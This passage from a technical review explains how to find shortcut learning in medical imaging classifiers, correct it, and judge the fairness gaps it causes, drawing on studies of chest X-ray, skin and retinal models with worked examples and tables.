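The researchers noticed many pacemakers in the second least accurate cluster. They retrained the model to do better on the images it classified least accurately, using membership of this cluster as the label instead of having people label pacemakers. On 200 test images with pacemaker labels, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is encouraging as a proof of concept, but with so few images each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 points. Comparing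 two models on the same images is somewhat more precise, but probably not precise enough to confirm the improvement.

Several clusters remained unexplained even though this collection has unusually rich records. Two clusters of side views had similar profiles but differed by 6 points in accuracy. Two others, both with many medical devices, had sensitivities of 39% and 15%, although the 39% figure has a margin of error of 18 points. Bissoto and colleagues suggest asking a specialist to look for a common feature in such clusters. If the specialist finds none, the hospital can still send similar patients for human review.

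### How often the search finds the real cause

Nobody knows the true hidden subsets in real data, so researchers test these methods by adding a known fault and checking whether the method finds it. For *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues added a fake hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, both more often when the heart was enlarged. Without labels for these marks, their method found clusters whose accuracy matched the true accuracy for each combination of marks. An audit that accounted for only one of the marks missed most of the accuracy gap.

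The same study found a cluster of real skin lesion photographs, showing 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, in which the model was right only 5% of the time. It must have called nearly all of the harmless lesions malignant. No recorded attribute, including the lesion's size and colour, had revealed a failure this large.

Subtler faults are harder to find. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained pneumothorax models on MIMIC-CXR images in which medical devices were associated with healthy lungs. Among the top ten images in a discovered cluster, an average of 57% showed the planted fault when the method used only images, and 64% when it also used file headers. Without clustering, the share among all misclassified images was 47%. For a fault that affected side views, which the headers record, the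 headers alone gave 91% against 30%. When the fault was wrong labels, only about half of the method's variants did better than no clustering.

Even these results are optimistic, because the method produced up to five clusters and the researchers reported whichever best matched the fault they had planted. An auditor would not know which one to choose. But the method also listed words that were unusually common in the reports of misclassified patients, and for the device shortcut these included "tube" and "line". Those words would give an auditor a good hint even if the cluster was impure. *LADDER* (2024), which also uses language to describe a model's failures, reports that Domino and a similar method often produce incoherent clusters.

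### Compare where two models look

Sometimes an auditor knows that a model uses an attribute such as sex to predict disease, but not which part of the image reveals that attribute. Attribution maps estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction, but looking at them one by one is unreliable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents OSCAR, a method for comparing these maps across a whole dataset.

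It needs three models: the disease model under test (T), a model that predicts the attribute (A), and a disease model trained on data in which the attribute does not predict the disease (B). OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by their contribution to the prediction, and takes the median rank of each region across all test images. It then measures how similar the rankings of T and A are after accounting for what both share with B:

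partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²) × (1 − r_AB²))

Each r is the correlation between two models' rankings. If T and A each have a correlation of 0.5 with B and a correlation of 0.25 with each other, their partial correlation is 0, meaning they agree no more than their similarity to B would predict. If their correlation with each other is 0.8 instead, the partial correlation is 0.73, which suggests that the disease model uses some of the same regions as the model that predicts the attribute.

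To test this, the researchers trained pleural effusion models on 10,000 CheXpert images in which almost all the images with an effusion were of women and almost all those without one were of men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image. It fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. In one of the networks, a probe for sex had nearly the same AUROC for the most biased model (0.92) as for the balanced one (0.91). Comparing the maps was therefore a better sign of reliance than encoding was.

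It was less successful at locating the cue. In photographs of faces, where a model used gender to predict hair colour, the maps highlighted the lower part of the face. Reducing the influence of such regions raised one network's accuracy in the worst-served group from 21% to 75%. On the chest X-rays, the highlighted regions were spread across the image. The same correction raised accuracy in that group from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% in another.

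One possible reason is that an average over the whole dataset hides cues that appear in different places in different patients. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore made a separate map for each image and clustered the maps. In CheXpert, the patterns linked to sex were concentrated around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while those linked to effusion were in the lungs. The clusters also helped to predict errors. When the researchers fitted them on half of the test images and used them to rank the other half by risk, the riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors.

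Evidence that the models relied on the highlighted regions is weaker. In one CheXpert network, accuracy differed by 41 points between the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and disease. Covering the regions that the clusters linked to sex narrowed this gap by 5.9 points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7 points on average. On tissue slides, where the shortcut was the hospital, covering the suspected regions widened the gap. Staining and scanner differences affect the whole slide, so there is no single region to cover.

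Both methods also require a recorded attribute and enough balanced data to train two more models. They suit an auditor who already suspects, perhaps from subgroup discovery, that the model uses a particular attribute as a shortcut and wants to know how the model detects it.

### Run several detectors at once

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that applies more than 20 detection methods to a model's embeddings, including probes, clustering and fairness measures. The auditor supplies the embeddings, the disease labels and an attribute such as sex, and the toolkit counts how many methods raise a warning.

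The researchers first tried 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings. Three raised a warning even when the groups did not differ, and four never raised one, however large the difference. Requiring at least seven warnings out of 12 eliminated false alarms in this test. Because three of the seven warnings were automatic and four methods never contributed, the rule in practice required four of the remaining five methods to agree. It also missed a weak shortcut, in which the affected numbers differed between groups by 0.2 standard deviations.

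On real chest X-rays, probes detected sex in most of the encoders but race in none, while a clustering method flagged both. Cajas and colleagues conclude that the embeddings represent sex in a simple, linear form and race in a more distributed one, so an auditor who relied on probes could wrongly decide that a model contained no information about race.

The warning is sensible, but their explanation is uncertain. Kim and colleagues' probes, trained on far more images, did detect race in chest X-ray embeddings. The toolkit's probes had at most 2,000 images and had to pass a fixed threshold. They also missed age in every encoder, and the full pattern of warnings was identical for age and race within each one. Cajas and colleagues attribute that match to the thresholds. Some of the disagreement between methods may therefore come from the thresholds and sample sizes rather than from how the embeddings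 store race.

Three of the thirteen methods always raise a warning. Of the other ten, between two and five flagged each attribute. These counts are modest, and they bear on whether a model encodes an attribute, not on whether its predictions depend on it.

### Confirm the finding on new patients

The main danger in all these searches is that, with enough clusters, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model detects 80% of disease cases in every type of patient, and an auditor divides the test set into 15 clusters with 50 ill patients each. On average, the worst cluster will appear to have a sensitivity of about 70%. Methods that use labels and predictions to find clusters with many errors increase this danger, as does trying several encoders or numbers of clusters and keeping the most dramatic result.

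An easy first check is to compare the clusters with random ones. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contained rather than by a network's embeddings, which may suppress such differences. They then made random clusters with the same sizes and shares of diseased images. The AUROC varied more between the real clusters than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. Chance can't explain this result, but the clusters may partly reflect which of four collections the images came from.

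This check shows that the clusters differ, but not that the worst one is as bad as it looks. To test that, the auditor should fix the clusters, assign new patients to them and measure the errors again. Bissoto and colleagues fitted their clusters on one set of images, measured performance on another and corrected for the number of comparisons. Once an auditor has formed a hypothesis by looking through the errors in a test set, that set can no longer independently confirm it.

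Even a large new test set may include few ill patients from a small cluster, so testing the suspected feature directly is often easier. If the feature is a pacemaker, the auditor could collect new X-rays of patients with and without one, have someone label them without seeing the model's predictions, and compare error rates among patients with similar disease.

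## Remove the shortcut or correct for it

When an auditor has good evidence that a model relies on a shortcut, a developer can change the training data, the training procedure, the final layer or the output scores. Remedies applied later in this sequence require less access to the model, so a hospital that has bought a model can usually change only the scores.

| Where it acts | Remedy | What it requires |
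|---|---|---|
| Training data | Rebalancing | Shortcut labels for the training images, some misaligned cases, full retraining |
| Training data | Image preprocessing | Full retraining and, for cropping or masking, software that locates the lungs |
| Training procedure | Group-robust optimisation, adversarial removal, disentanglement | Usually labels for the shortcut or patient group, full retraining, careful tuning |
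| Final layer | Retraining on balanced data | Embeddings and a small balanced set of labelled images |
| Output | Recalibration | A labelled validation set, and knowledge of whether each new patient has the shortcut |
| Output | Group thresholds | A labelled validation set, and each new patient's group |

### Change the training data

Rebalancing removes the correlation that made the shortcut useful. Suppose 375 of 1,000 training images show both a pneumothorax and a drain, 375 show neither, 125 show only a pneumothorax, and 125 show only a drain. If the developer shows the model each image from the last two groups three times as often, a drain no longer predicts a pneumothorax, and relying on it no longer lowers the training loss.

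Müller and Berens tested rebalancing on a much stronger correlation. They trained models to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert images, 95% of which showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. In one test set the correlation was reversed, so 95% of the images showed either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.46 on this set, slightly worse than guessing, and rebalancing raised it to 0.84.

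The developer has to make the disease equally common in training images with and without the shortcut feature, because equalising the sizes of the patient groups can leave the shortcut in place. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) examined a model for primary open-angle glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. The model missed the disease more often in women, in people under 60 and in people who were not Black. The disease was less common in each of these groups. Among people aged 60 or over, 9.0% had it, compared with 2.6% of younger people. Showing the model twice as many images of younger people would leave their prevalence at 2.6%, so it could still learn to treat youth as evidence against glaucoma. The study also warns that balancing group sizes may not always be a solution.

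Rebalancing also needs enough misaligned cases. Repeating the same few images adds no new patients. The early COVID-19 collections that took every positive image from one source had no misaligned images to repeat.

Preprocessing tries to remove the shortcut from the image before the model receives it. Sutariya and Petersen (March 2026) tested three methods that might make race harder to recognise on chest X-rays. Masking blacked out everything beyond a margin around the lungs. Cropping cut the image down to a rectangle containing them. The third method, CLAHE, evened out contrast within small tiles of the image. They trained disease models on 34,400 MIMIC-CXR images, one per patient, and also tested them on 51,627 CheXpert images:

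| Method | AUROC for race, MIMIC-CXR / CheXpert | AUROC for disease, MIMIC-CXR / CheXpert | Racial gap in disease AUROC, MIMIC-CXR / CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 / 0.623 | 0.764 / 0.742 | 0.033 / 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 / 0.566 | 0.759 / 0.696 | 0.032 / 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 / 0.593 | 0.763 / 0.738 | 0.035 / 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 / 0.624 | 0.765 / 0.738 | 0.028 / 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduced racial encoding on the CheXpert images with almost no loss of accuracy. Masking reduced encoding further but made the diagnoses noticeably worse, perhaps because the edges of the mask are themselves artificial features.

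The case for cropping as a fairness remedy is weaker. Cropping did not reduce encoding on MIMIC-CXR, where the racial gap was, if anything, slightly larger than without preprocessing. CLAHE did not reduce encoding at all, yet it narrowed the gap on CheXpert almost as much as cropping did. The study gives no margins of error for these gaps and did not measure error rates at a threshold. Cropping is easy enough to try, but it cannot help with a shortcut that remains in the cropped image, such as a chest drain.

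### Change the training procedure

Group-robust optimisation changes how much weight each patient gets during training. After each batch of images, the best-known version, GroupDRO, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. A related method, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels. It trains one model, finds the cases that model got wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those cases.

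These methods have done poorly on chest X-rays. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, by Haoran Zhang and colleagues, compared nine methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. None significantly outperformed balancing the group sizes, and GroupDRO did not significantly improve results for the worst-served group. Just Train Twice seemed to produce models that were less accurate and worse calibrated.

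Zhang and colleagues tried to correct gaps between groups in general, not just gaps already traced to a shortcut, so some of the gaps may have had causes that no training method could fix. Their main results concern the "no finding" label. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that software had given this label and found that only 64.1% of the labels were correct.

Adversarial removal targets a named shortcut. As in the negative settings of shortcut testing, the encoder learns to make the shortcut hard to predict from the embedding. Disentanglement instead splits the embedding into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the shortcut. The model then minimises

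total loss = prediction loss + λ × dependence between the two parts

where λ sets how heavily dependence counts. Müller and Berens compared several measures of dependence. Distance correlation is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent. So is mutual information, but estimating it requires another neural network. These are their main results for effusion:

| Method | Accuracy of predicting sex from the disease part (chance is 50%) | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, reversed test | Training time in minutes |
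|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 0.79 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 67% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Adversarial removal | 69% | 0.83 | 0.64 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 76% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 54% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 52% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 |

Müller and Berens favour combining distance correlation with rebalancing. On the X-rays, the combination scored only 0.01 AUROC higher than rebalancing alone, while results varied by 0.04 or 0.05 between training runs. It helped more on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut, scoring 0.98 on the reversed test compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone. A developer could reasonably start with rebalancing and add the distance correlation penalty only if the shortcut persists.

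The table gives another reason not to judge a model by what it encodes. Sex was about as easy to predict after rebalancing as after adversarial removal, yet the rebalanced model did far better on the reversed test.

The benefits were smaller when the correlation was weaker than 95%, as most real correlations are. On the retinal scans, clear improvements appeared only when the correlation reached about 90%. Each embedding had just four numbers, and the study measured AUROC for men and women together, not the error rates of each group.

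### Retrain only the final layer

If the encoder has learned real signs of disease alongside the shortcut, replacing the model's final layer might be enough to correct for the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting freezes the encoder and trains a new final layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the disease. This takes much less compute than full retraining, and it works with foundation models whose encoders the developer cannot change.

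Kina and Petersen (September 2026) tried it on their drain-dependent pneumothorax detector. AUROC on misaligned cases rose from 0.23 to 0.45, still below chance, while AUROC on aligned cases fell from 0.995 to 0.81. The results varied widely between runs. AUROC on misaligned cases also rose from 0.57 to 0.63 with one frozen foundation model and from 0.64 to 0.69 with another. Their validation set contained only 577 images, about a quarter of them misaligned, so a larger balanced set might have worked better.

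### Recalibrate the scores

Kina and Petersen got better results without retraining the model. They treat shortcut learning as a calibration problem, because ordinary training calibrates the model to a different disease prevalence in patients with a drain than in patients without one. On balanced data, its scores are too high for patients with a drain and too low for those without.

The remedy is to convert all scores to the same prevalence. If a score r comes from patients with a training prevalence of π, the score at a common prevalence π* is

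new score = (π*/π) × r / [(π*/π) × r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) × (1 − r)]

Suppose the prevalence in training is 75% with a drain and 25% without one, and the common prevalence is 50%. For a patient with a drain and a score of 0.75, the first term is (0.5/0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5 and the second is (0.5/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5, so the new score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A score of 0.25 without a drain also becomes 0.5. The two new scores should be equal, because a model that used only the drain and no information from the lungs would give the original scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

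The conversion preserves evidence from the lungs. In this example, the formula divides the odds of disease by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for everyone else, so a score of 0.9 with a drain and a score of 0.5 without one both become 0.75.

The researchers fitted one calibration curve for patients with drains and another for patients without, weighting the validation images so that ill and healthy patients counted equally. They tested this method on CheXpert and on SIIM-ACR, another public pneumothorax collection. The two foundation models in the table, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, had frozen encoders.

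| Model and test data | AUROC, aligned cases | AUROC, misaligned cases |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

The fall from 0.995 to 0.73 is less informative than the rise to 0.73 on misaligned cases, because the 0.995 came largely from recognising drains. To reach 0.73 on misaligned cases, the network must have learned something about pneumothorax itself, which the drain signal had masked. Kina and Petersen conclude that the head limited performance more than the embedding did.

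Recalibration shifts the scores of patients with drains relative to those of patients without them, but it doesn't change how patients rank within each group. If a model couldn't tell ill patients from healthy ones among those with drains, it still won't be able to after recalibration.

The test sets were also small, with 100 images each. If the images are split equally among the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.14. The increase from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between remedies could be. After correction, both foundation models performed better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones, which may mean the correction went too far.

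The biggest practical problem is that the hospital must know whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen labelled most of their CheXpert images with a drain detector that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and they discarded the cases it was unsure about, which a hospital can't do. If the hospital's software overlooked a drain, the formula would multiply the odds by three instead of dividing them by three, making them nine times as high as they should be.

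Recalibrated scores also differ from patients' actual risks. Where most patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, a patient with a drain and a score of 0.5 is more likely than not to have a pneumothorax. This difference matters less if the doctor can see the drain and take it into account.

Kina and Petersen also built the idea into training by penalizing differences in average score between patients with and without drains, separately for the ill and the healthy. This method outperformed the other training methods they tried. But equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates. When Parikh and colleagues applied a similar penalty to men and women in census data, the average scores became equal, but the gap in equalized odds rose from 0.055 to about 0.08 at the stronger settings.

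Neither version has been tested directly on a gap between patient groups. Recalibration should narrow the gap between men and women that comes from drains, because it makes sensitivity more similar for patients with and without a drain, but the study did not measure this.

### Should a model lose all information about a patient's group?

Parikh and colleagues (September 2026) argue that when disease prevalence differs between groups, completely erasing a shortcut such as sex or race from the embedding is the wrong goal and can create new bias.

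The argument has two steps. If the embeddings of two groups have exactly the same distribution, so do the scores, because the head receives nothing else. Any threshold then gives the same share of positive results, d, in both groups, which is demographic parity. In a group with prevalence p, the share of wrong results must be at least the difference between p and d, since the number of positive results does not match the number of ill patients. Adding the two groups gives

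error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |p_A − d| + |p_B − d| ≥ |p_A − p_B|

Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B have the condition, and a model must flag the same share of each group. Flagging 15% means misclassifying at least 5% of the patients in each group. Flagging 20% could leave group A with no errors, but at least 10% of group B would be misclassified.

Parikh and colleagues also studied a milder goal of making the embeddings of ill men match those of ill women, and those of healthy men match those of healthy women. Meeting this goal implies equalized odds but still lets the share of positive results differ with prevalence. They compared the two goals on predicting who had a high-level job from Dutch census data and on detecting oedema (fluid in the lungs) in CheXpert images. They increased the difference in prevalence between the sexes by removing half of the positive cases among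 women.

| | Census: AUROC | Census: equalized-odds gap | Oedema: AUROC | Oedema: equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Full removal of sex | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Removal within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The census result is a clear example of the harm they predict. Prevalence in the training data was 20% for women and 62% for men, and forcing the two groups to look alike made the model less accurate and less fair.

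The X-ray results fit their argument less well. Full removal halved the equalized-odds gap for oedema and narrowed the gap for an enlarged heart from 0.09 to 0.05. The lower bound hardly matters for oedema, because its prevalence differed by only about 10 percentage points and a model with an AUROC of 0.83 makes more errors than that anyway. Some information about sex also remained after removal, since a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.62.

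Still, the oedema gap was only 0.02 at a medium setting and widened again with stronger removal. Calibration was also worse at the strongest setting, where the model overestimated women's risk of oedema by 6.9 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3.2. The ordinary model was within about 1.3 points for both.

Several other studies report that this family of methods makes models fairer at no cost in accuracy:

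- Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) describes a method by Yupeng Zhang and colleagues that makes a model's diagnostic certainty more alike across patient groups. The sensitivity gap fell from 50 to 26 percentage points for skin lesions and from 41 to 31 for glaucoma, while the AUROC rose slightly in both.
- *FairMed-VLM* aligns groups within each label. Across six imaging benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.3% and the demographic parity gap fell from 14.2% to 6.2%.
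- AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that sex-balanced sampling combined with adversarial training narrowed gaps between men and women in pneumonia detection and kept the AUROC at 0.864.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that methods like these may help because they remove the information only partly. Ordinary models encode sex more strongly than they need to, and weakening that encoding can keep them from over-relying on it. Their own adversarial models fit this account, since probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, yet the equalized-odds gaps were only 0.03 for oedema and 0.04 for an enlarged heart.

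This is plausible, but Parikh and colleagues did not probe the models from those other studies. The positive results are also weaker evidence against the proof than they seem. The first method aligns certainty and doesn't try to erase the attribute, and *FairMed-VLM* aligns groups within each label, which the proof does not rule out. The pneumonia study also changed the sampling. A smaller demographic parity gap is not clearly an improvement for a diagnostic model.

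The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Reducing the encoding of a patient attribute can help, as Brown and colleagues found for race and an enlarged heart, but erasing it completely is a poor goal unless prevalence is nearly equal across groups. Removing it within each diagnosis is safer, but if one group's patients are more severely ill, the method has to treat different severities as the same to make the groups match.

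### Levelling down

A remedy can close a gap in error rates without helping anyone. Suppose a model detects 90% of disease cases in group A and 80% in group B. If the developer lowers detection in group A to 80%, the gap disappears, but detection in group B has not improved.

Zhang and colleagues tested fairness penalties on chest X-rays. Three of their methods added a term to the training loss that penalized departures from equalized odds. With a heavy enough penalty, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between race groups shrank to zero, but AUROC dropped sharply and calibration worsened for every group. No setting improved any group's overall performance, and wherever sensitivity rose, specificity fell. When the researchers instead chose the settings that gave the worst-served group the best AUROC, the penalties were weak and the gaps remained.

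This happens because a penalty on differences rewards equality and nothing else. A model that gives every patient the same score satisfies it perfectly.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that levelling down harms the better-served group without directly benefiting the other, and question whether such avoidable harm is ethically or legally justifiable. In medicine the objection is hard to answer, because the extra harm consists of missed diagnoses or needless procedures. Someone might defend a small loss in one group if it led to a real gain in another, for example by freeing up scanner time, but the gain has to be measurable in the results.

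*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* therefore advises against reporting only the gap or only the worst group's accuracy. An auditor should list each group's performance before and after the correction. A correction that narrows a gap from 10 points to 2 deserves approval if the worse-served group gained 8 points, but not if the better-served group lost 8.

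### Separate thresholds for patient groups

The easiest way to equalise sensitivity is to give each patient group its own decision threshold. A hospital can do this without retraining the model or having access to its internals. The method suits gaps that arise from where the threshold is set, which Lotfinia and colleagues distinguish from differences in how well the model ranks patients.

The main ethical objection to group-specific thresholds is that two patients with the same risk may receive different care. Suppose the scores are well calibrated and a guideline recommends follow-up at a risk of 10%. To equalise sensitivity, a hospital sets the threshold at 8% for women and 12% for men. A woman with a risk of 9% then gets follow-up, and a man with a risk of 11% doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also note that correcting for equalized odds usually shifts the effective threshold for at least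 one group, so decisions no longer match the risk levels that clinical guidelines recommend. Based on their results, they agree with earlier work that favours using the most accurate risk estimate and one threshold for everyone.

The objection that separate thresholds are unequal treatment is much weaker when the scores are wrong for one group. If doctors failed to record half of the cases in group B, a score of 10% there might correspond to a true risk of 20%. A single threshold would then treat patients with the same true risk differently depending on their group. Recalibrating group B's scores against carefully checked labels would fix this and keep one threshold, which is easier to explain to doctors and patients than separate thresholds by race.

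Using a separate threshold for each group also has practical problems. The hospital needs to know every patient's group when it uses the model, and records of race are often missing or don't fit a patient of mixed ancestry. Thresholds for small groups are imprecise, especially if the hospital divides patients by race, sex and age together. Thresholds by X-ray view avoid using race, but they help only with the part of the gap that comes from the view.

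Adjusting a model's output does not always work either. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested several adjustments on an early warning system that an outside vendor controls. A hospital that buys a model is in a similar position, though the system tested was not an imaging system. Tuning one shared threshold for fairness changed little, and fitting a separate correction for each group mostly reproduced the results of ordinary calibration. A third method, which changes decisions in uncertain cases, widened the difference in positive rates between international and domestic groups from 16 to 21 percentage points.

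For rare findings on chest X-rays, *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) found that choosing thresholds more carefully could reduce missed cases in patient groups, but many cases still went undetected. The paper recommends its approach as a way to measure fairness, not as a remedy ready for clinical use.

### Match the remedy to the cause

No remedy is best for every gap, and a remedy for the wrong cause can do harm. These are reasonable first choices:

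| Diagnosed cause | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a device, such as a drain | Rebalance disease against the device, or recalibrate if retraining is impossible | Unreliable records of who has the device |
| The model relies on the hospital or scanner | Balance prevalence across sites, or recalibrate by site | Failure if one site supplied only ill or only healthy patients |
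| The model uses age, sex or race as a shortcut | Balance prevalence across groups, then reduce encoding within each diagnosis | Worse calibration, or loss of real differences in severity |
| One group's scores are too high or too low, but ranking is equally good | Recalibrate that group's scores against checked labels | Copying errors in the labels into the correction |
| Prevalence really differs between groups | Keep the information, and choose the threshold on clinical grounds | Higher error rates for patients who are unusual in their group |
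| Labels are less accurate for one group | Relabel the test set first, then the training set | Any other remedy aims at the wrong answer |
| The model ranks one group's patients less accurately | Collect more and better images from that group | Levelling down, if a deadline forces a quick fix |

When the cause is still uncertain, rebalancing is usually the best experiment to try first. It is simple, and in the two benchmarks more elaborate training methods rarely beat some form of it by much. If the gap barely changes, the suspected shortcut was probably not the main cause.

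After any correction, the auditor should repeat the whole audit. Müller and Berens warn, citing DeGrave and colleagues, that a model can contain several redundant shortcuts and switch to another when it loses the first. A COVID-19 detector that can no longer use the marker in the corner of the X-ray might use the brightness of the image border instead, and it would score just as well on a test set from the same hospitals.

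## Test the model at a new hospital and monitor it in use

A correction that closes a gap in error rates between patient groups at one hospital may not close it at another. Developers often measure fairness on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A hospital that buys the model therefore needs an external test, which uses data from a hospital that supplied no training data.

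### Fairness at home and elsewhere

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections: CheXpert, NIH, SIIM-ACR, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. The models covered four labels (no finding, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart), four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together) and six training methods. They trained each combination with 12 settings, and ran each setting from three random starting points.

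The researchers measured each gap as the difference between two groups in the miss rate, the share of disease cases the model missed. For age, they compared groups such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients aged 80 to 100. On new MIMIC-CXR images, ordinary models had age gaps of up to 30 percentage points. The researchers repeated this analysis on eye and skin images. For retinopathy, a disease of the retina, the miss rate differed by 43 points between people aged 18 to 40 and people aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between the sexes. On skin images, the gaps were below 2 points.

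Models that encoded more information about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

Corrections worked well on data from the same source as the training data. For an enlarged heart, the miss rate of ordinary models differed by 20 percentage points between the two age groups. GroupDRO and adversarial removal produced models that closed this gap with a similar AUROC. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* had found little benefit from GroupDRO, but it measured whether the worst-served group did better. Yang and colleagues measured the size of the gap, which can shrink without any group doing better. However, for "no finding", their models with a smaller gap in missed disease tended to have a larger difference in calibration between groups, with correlations from −0.45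 to −0.85 depending on the attribute.

Models with a higher AUROC on the home data generally had a higher AUROC on the external images too. Fairness carried over much less reliably. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gaps on the home and external data was 0.98, so the models that were fairest on the home data were also the fairest on the external data. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer on the home data tended to be less fair on the external data. Of the 16 pairs of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

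Some of this inconsistency may be noise. The pneumothorax comparison was between white men and Black women, and the home test set had 5,027 images of Black women. If pneumothorax was as common among them as in MIMIC-CXR overall (3.4%), only about 170 of those images showed it. The external images used for race must also have come from CheXpert alone, because the other four collections do not record race. But noise would normally pull a correlation towards zero rather than make it significantly negative.

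### Why fairness does not carry over

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, explain the problem with a causal diagram. In words, a simple version looks like this:

- patient group → disease → image → model's score
- patient group → image
- hospital → patient group, disease and image

Each arrow means that one thing affects another. Age, for instance, affects which diseases a patient is likely to have and how a healthy chest looks on an X-ray. The hospital affects all three parts of the data: which patients come in, how common each disease is within a group and how doctors label it, and what the images look like.

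The diagram helps predict when a model's fairness will carry over to a new hospital. If the model and its threshold are fixed, its sensitivity in older women will be the same at two hospitals as long as ill older women have the same distribution of images at both. If this holds for every group, and for healthy patients as well as ill ones, the gaps between groups in sensitivity and false positive rate will stay the same, even if the group mix or prevalence changes.

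The condition is strict, and the X-ray collections in Yang and colleagues' study show how much can differ between hospitals:

| | MIMIC-CXR, Boston | CheXpert, Stanford | NIH, Bethesda | PadChest, Alicante | VinDr, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal images | 64.5% | 85.5% | 100% | 69.1% | 100% |
| Patients aged 80 to 100 | 15.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Effusion | 20.0% | 38.6% | 11.9% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
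| Pneumothorax | 3.4% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| No finding | 39.8% | 10.0% | 53.8% | 34.9% | 41.2% |

Hospitals whose prevalence differs this much usually see different kinds of patient, so the ill patients in a group probably differ in severity too. Prevalence can also affect error rates through the choice of threshold. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the F1 score, and the threshold that does so depends on prevalence. A hospital with a different prevalence that chose its threshold the same way would therefore get different error rates.

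A shortcut can create a new gap in error rates between patient groups at a new hospital, even if the model doesn't change. For example, the invented pneumothorax detector finds 95% of cases with a chest drain and 60% of cases without one. If half of the men and half of the women with a pneumothorax have drains at the first hospital, sensitivity is the same in both sexes. If 60% of these men and 40% of these women have drains at the second hospital, sensitivity there is 81% in men and 74% in women.

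Schrouff and colleagues found a similar surprise in a real model, which they trained to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category, from photographs of 12,024 cases at 17 American sites. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on new American cases, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

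The team then tested for each of the three arrows from the hospital and found them all. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories differed significantly in frequency between the sites. The photographs also differed between the sites among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, among older women with one condition, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. These tests identify differences between the sites, but not which one caused the gap.

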